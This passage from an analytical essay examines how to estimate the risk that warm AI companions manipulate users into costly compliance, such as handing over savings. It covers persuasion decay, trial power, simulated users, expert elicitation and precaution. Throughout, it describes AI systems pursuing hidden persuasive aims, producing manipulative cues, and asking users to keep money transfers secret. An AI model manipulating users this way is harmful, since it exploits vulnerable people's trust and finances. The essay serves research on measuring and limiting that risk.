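The study did not test whether repeated conversations compound, so its data cannot show whether 13 or 44 is the better estimate. They also don't establish exponential decay, because many curves fit two measurements, one taken straight after the conversation and one months later. If the effect of each conversation fell to 1.9 points within a week and stayed there, and these effects added up, six months of weekly conversations would produce 12.9 + 25 × 1.9, or about 60 points.

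*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against such an early drop. A chatbot tried to shift the moral judgements of 53 young adults, and the shift had not faded when 47 of them returned about two weeks later. The abstract describes the effect as growing stronger, but the ratings straight after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. The result is consistent with either slow decay or no decay, because with a half-life of 3.6 months about 91% of an effect would remain after two weeks, and a study this small couldn't distinguish that from 100%.

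In Kalla's eight-week trial, covert arguments barely changed people's views. This is a reason to doubt that repetition alone has much effect, though his participants may have heard few arguments.

A fairly cheap experiment could help distinguish these possibilities by holding two conversations a week apart. The total shift should be about 25 points if the effects add up, 22 if each conversation covers a share of the remaining distance, and 13 if the second only renews the effect of the first. Ten conversations would separate the 22-point and 13-point cases much further, to 43 points against 13. Researchers should measure opinions before and after each conversation to see how much of the effect lasts the week. This design would only test repetition, so they would also need a comparison with a new persuader each week to learn whether familiarity adds anything.

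### When a trial finds no serious harm

Suppose a trial of 2,000 people records no serious event, such as a suicide attempt or the loss of someone's savings. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no event is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / 2,000, or 1,500 per million, which is the 95% upper limit on the risk. More generally, after no events among *n* people, the limit is about 3 / *n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

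The example is hypothetical, though Kirk and colleagues ran a trial of about this size. Their participants reported only technical faults, which is reassuring about distress during the conversations. But those reports don't amount to a search for serious events, and someone whom an AI is persuading to hand over their savings may see nothing to report.

The limit of 1,500 per million is the highest risk that fits the result reasonably well, but a risk of zero also fits. For a product with 100 million users, that range means anywhere from no victims to 150,000.

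Larger trials help slowly. Suppose a serious event befalls 1 person in 10,000 without the AI and 2 in 10,000 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. Paying participants roughly £40 each, the pay for a month-long trial, would alone cost nearly £19 million. A large AI company could reach that many users through an ordinary product test, but no university has run a companion trial near that scale.

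Enrolling more people doesn't help if the trial screens out those at risk. If 1% of the population is vulnerable, 1 in 100 of them would come to serious harm, and nobody else would, then the true rate of serious harm is 100 per million. A trial that excludes vulnerable people would record no serious harm, however many others it enrolled.

Recruiting only vulnerable people would make the study far smaller. If the AI doubled their risk from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. But researchers would expect about 23 additional people to be seriously harmed, all of them people an ethics board most wants to protect. An open study with close monitoring could look for early warning signs in this population, such as secrecy about money, and stop well before a loss. Its results would then depend on whether those signs are good proxies for the harm.

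### Multiplying the links

The obvious way to complete the chain is to multiply. Kirk's team found one additional person with signs of dependency for every 23 who had a warm AI instead of a cold one. Gressel and colleagues found a 28-point gap in compliance between an AI partner and a human one. Multiplying the two gives

1/23 × 0.28 = 0.012

The studies' figures describe different things, so they don't support the conclusion that a warm AI would lead 1.2% of its users to do something they would otherwise refuse.

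| | Kirk and colleagues | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,028 adults, representative of the UK | 22 volunteers, mostly from a university network |
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B, steered to be warm or cold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o |
| What people knew | They were talking to an AI | They believed their partner was human |
| Comparison | A cold version of the same AI | A person with six hours of training |
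| Request | None | Install a harmless app |

The multiplication is valid only if the 28 points measure how much dependency changes compliance. But Kirk's participants never received a request, and Gressel's team did not compare attached people with unattached ones.

The product would be incomplete even if both figures came from the same people, because it counts only those whom warmth makes dependent. Suppose warmth also made everyone else 2 points more likely to comply, because they liked the AI. That would add 22/23 × 2, or 1.9 points, more than the entire original product. Alternatively, the people who become dependent might be obliging to begin with, and would have complied with a cold AI as well.

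Sampling error makes the figure even less precise. The p-value for the 1-in-23 result implies that warmth raised the share of people with signs of dependency by between 0 and 9 percentage points. The gap in compliance could be anywhere from −4 to 59 points, depending on how many people said yes to both partners. Multiplying the extremes gives an effect on installing an app of between slightly below zero and about 5%. To extend this estimate to a request involving £8,000, we would also have to multiply by the share of the effect that remains when the request is costly, and we don't know that share.

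Measuring the combined effect of links 1 and 2 directly would give a better estimate than multiplying separate figures for each. A trial can do this by randomising warmth and then having every version of the AI make the same request. The result would include any effect of warmth that doesn't come through dependency. The companion trial that ends with a request for part of participants' accumulated pay would measure the combined effect when the amount requested is modest. The result would still have to be extrapolated to larger amounts, but it would replace two borrowed figures and several assumptions.

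### Which way the omissions push

Even when we can't calculate a correction, we can often tell whether an omission makes an estimate too low or too high.

These studies include few vulnerable people, which probably makes a risk estimate based on them too low. Short exposure lowers the estimate too if bonds keep growing, although Kirk's participants also tired of the warm AI as the weeks passed. Cautious choices of subject matter probably have the same effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided extreme or high-stakes harms and acknowledges that it may therefore underestimate how strong manipulation can be.

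Studies also use models that are old by the time the results appear. Kirk's team needed an open model and chose one they describe as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems. Across the 100 models they rated, relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. Newer models may therefore create stronger bonds, although the warmest version in the trial produced less attachment than a moderately warm one.

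Greater capability may matter less in a romance fraud than in a debate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over coached champion debaters disappeared. An AI posing as an admirer has to text like a person, so it would lose the advantage of longer, faster replies. Estimates of persuasion from unrestricted chatbots could therefore be too high for fraud, at least where persuasion depends on information.

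Paying people for their attention also tends to inflate estimates. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers doubt that people would easily stay engaged that long outside a paid survey. This matters a great deal for a stranger who sends unsolicited messages, but much less for a companion app, whose users already spend their evenings on it without being paid.

Experiments also inflate estimates of the risk because the setting is safe and there is no relative or bank that might intervene. But relatives and banks could become less protective over a long relationship if the person sees less of their family, or if the AI asks them to keep a money transfer secret.

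We can't assume these errors cancel out. Suppose an estimate of 1% has three independent sources of bias, each of which could make it up to three times too high or too low. The true figure could be from 0.04% to 27%. Listing the direction of each bias still helps, because it shows which study would narrow the range most. That is probably one that includes heavy users for a companion app, and it may be one that lets a friend or a bank interrupt for fraud.

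### Simulated users

Researchers could have language models play thousands of users who talk to an AI companion for months of simulated time before it asks for their savings. This would harm no one, but the results would be informative only if the simulated users responded as people do.

The simplest way to build a simulated user is to describe a person and instruct the model to stay in character. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested seven models as the user of a companion app and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because safety warnings did not interrupt its role-play. As a check, each character filled in a mental health questionnaire, and all scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition. This shows that the model can describe depression consistently, but it is almost no evidence about whether a depressed person would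 follow a companion's advice.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) built its characters from richer material, using chat histories that people had donated, with a median of 364 sessions per person, and imitated each person's way of writing. Three reviewers read 20 messages for each character in a sample, half of them real and half simulated, and found the simulated ones consistent with the character. This is a better test, but a character could sound like someone without making the same decisions.

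Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people step by step in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants rated a belief after every message from a persuasive AI. About half of the people barely changed their ratings. The others' ratings changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back.

The researchers built a simulated user around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims, the network adjusts the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. They compared this simulated user with language models that were only told to play a person.

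One test used a persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. This moved the instructed models further than real arguments from GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 barely changed the simulated person's view, while repetition moved it by 89 points out of 100. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, repetition came first or second with the instructed models and last with the Bayesian one. A developer who relied on the wrong simulation could therefore guard against the wrong tactic.

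The Bayesian version also scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the instructed models, but a language model assigned those scores. The three simulations hardly differed in how closely they matched the final beliefs of particular people.

The evidence closest to link 3 comes from *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), which analysed 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in payment. Chen gave a simulated customer the start of a real conversation, had it write the next message and compared that with the customer's actual message.

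The simulation matched eventual buyers almost exactly but understated resistance among non-buyers. Real non-buyers expressed resistance in 25.1% of the messages, and simulated ones in 13.5%. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not solve the problem, because the simulated buyers then lost interest too. Although the simulated customers did not invent purchases, they kept considering offers that real people had dismissed. That is a serious fault for estimating costly compliance, because most people asked for their savings will presumably refuse.

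Simulated users might also be too hard to persuade in some ways. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did and more to signs of credibility. A simulation with that bias could underestimate how persuasive a companion is when it says it is lonely and overestimate how persuasive it is when it cites an expert. Models and people also agreed only slightly about which arguments changed someone's mind, with kappa values from 0.08 to 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

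*The Hidden Puppet Master* set an easier task. Four models read real conversations in which 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice, then predicted how far each person's belief had changed. In many of these conversations, the AI was pursuing a hidden aim. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, so the transcripts contained some useful information about belief change.

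The typical error, however, was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change for every participant would have done almost as well. GPT-4o predicted too little change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much. Adding people's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions. The models were also given each person's real replies, which a simulation would have to generate.

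Simulating the user can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than in those with real ones. A company that tested its model only in simulation would mismeasure the model's behaviour as well as the user's.

None of these checks covers a relationship lasting months. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companionship, gives its characters a summary of earlier conversations and runs a single session of 20 turns, with no human baseline. *MatrAIx* (2026), a project to simulate a world population of 8.3 billion characters, calls for stronger validation against long-term human data before anyone uses such simulations to assess safety.

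Some long-term human data exist, including the donated chat histories. *Living with AI Companions* also followed Character.AI users for about a year. But there are no data on people who were randomly assigned to different relationships with an AI, talked with it for months, and were then asked to make the same sacrifice. Validating simulated users as a substitute for the unethical experiment would require such data, which can only be collected by running that experiment.

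Researchers could test simulated users on smaller predictions. Before the next month-long trial begins, a team could simulate it under the same conditions and publish the results: whether sadness at parting rises in the last week, whether moderate warmth has the largest effect, and how many users give away £20 of their pay. Publishing beforehand matters because a model's training data may include trials that are already public. If a simulation passed several such tests, its predictions about slightly larger requests would deserve some weight.

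### Asking experts

Another way to estimate a missing quantity is to ask experts. In structured expert elicitation, which risk analysts have used for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, each expert gives a range as well as a best guess. The experts usually answer separately first, then discuss their reasons and revise. In some methods, the organisers also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the right answer about as often as their stated confidence implies.

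Experts have some advantages over simulated users. A fraud investigator knows how often a bank's phone call stops a transfer, and a psychologist who treats dependent users has met people whom trials exclude. Experts can also explain why they are unsure. But none of them has seen results from the decisive experiment either. If ten experts have all read the same trial of 22 people, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent studies.

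How the experts' answers are combined can matter as much as the answers. Suppose five experts put the share of users who would lose their savings at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 2.4%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference in either direction alike, is 0.4%. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. Publishing all five figures, with the assumptions behind them, is more honest than choosing one average. The expert who said 10% may have had romance fraud in mind, while the one who said 0.01% was thinking of ordinary assistants, in which case they don't disagree.

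Organisers can also ask experts about each link separately and include questions that a forthcoming trial will answer. The results would show which experts are good at predicting short-term bonds and responses to small requests. An expert who is right about a £20 request may still be wrong about an £8,000 one, but accurate predictions are a better reason to listen to someone than their confidence.

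### Precaution or doubt

People who accept the same range can still disagree about what to do. Those who favour precaution point out that the decisive evidence is missing because collecting it would hurt people. Waiting for it means waiting until the harm has occurred outside the laboratory, when millions of people may already have formed bonds with these products. Kirk and colleagues lean towards precaution when they describe early deployment decisions as a critical window.

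Sceptics reply that fears about persuasion have often gone beyond the evidence. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that subliminal messages in a cinema had made people buy more Coca-Cola and popcorn, but he later withdrew the claim. Limited attention and existing opinions have always made lasting persuasion difficult, and as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes, AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. Sceptics therefore argue that an unmeasured danger shouldn't justify restricting products that many people enjoy.

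Much of the dispute is about when a lack of evidence is a reason to doubt a danger. It is a reason only to the extent that someone has looked in a way that would probably have found the danger. If the risk of serious harm were 1,500 per million, a trial of 2,000 people would record no events only 5% of the time, so finding none would be a good reason to doubt a risk that high. If the risk were 10 per million, the trial would record no events 98% of the time, so finding none would be hardly any reason to doubt it. Nobody has run the forbidden experiment, and that would be equally true if the effect were enormous or zero, so the lack of results from it supports neither side.

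The decision then depends on the cost of acting. Suppose the annual risk that a companion app costs a user £8,000 is between 0 and 1,500 per million. A rule against recommending investments might cost each user 50p a year in inconvenience and prevent half of the losses. It would be worthwhile if the risk were above 125 per million (0.50 / 4,000), and most of the range is above that. Banning warm companions might prevent all of the losses but deprive each user of something they value at £20 a year. The ban would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2,500 per million (20 / 8,000), which is outside the range. Someone could therefore support the rule and oppose the ban without knowing the exact risk.

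This calculation counts only money. Including even a small chance of suicide could justify much stronger measures, while including the comfort some lonely users get from a companion would weaken the case for them. The calculation also assumes that the upper limit holds for the people most at risk, but a limit from a trial that excluded those people does not apply to them.

Why evidence is missing should also affect who has to provide it. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, but a company already has the records that would show whether its most attached users spend more after an emotional appeal. If it chooses not to analyze those records, or doesn't publish what it finds, it has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt.
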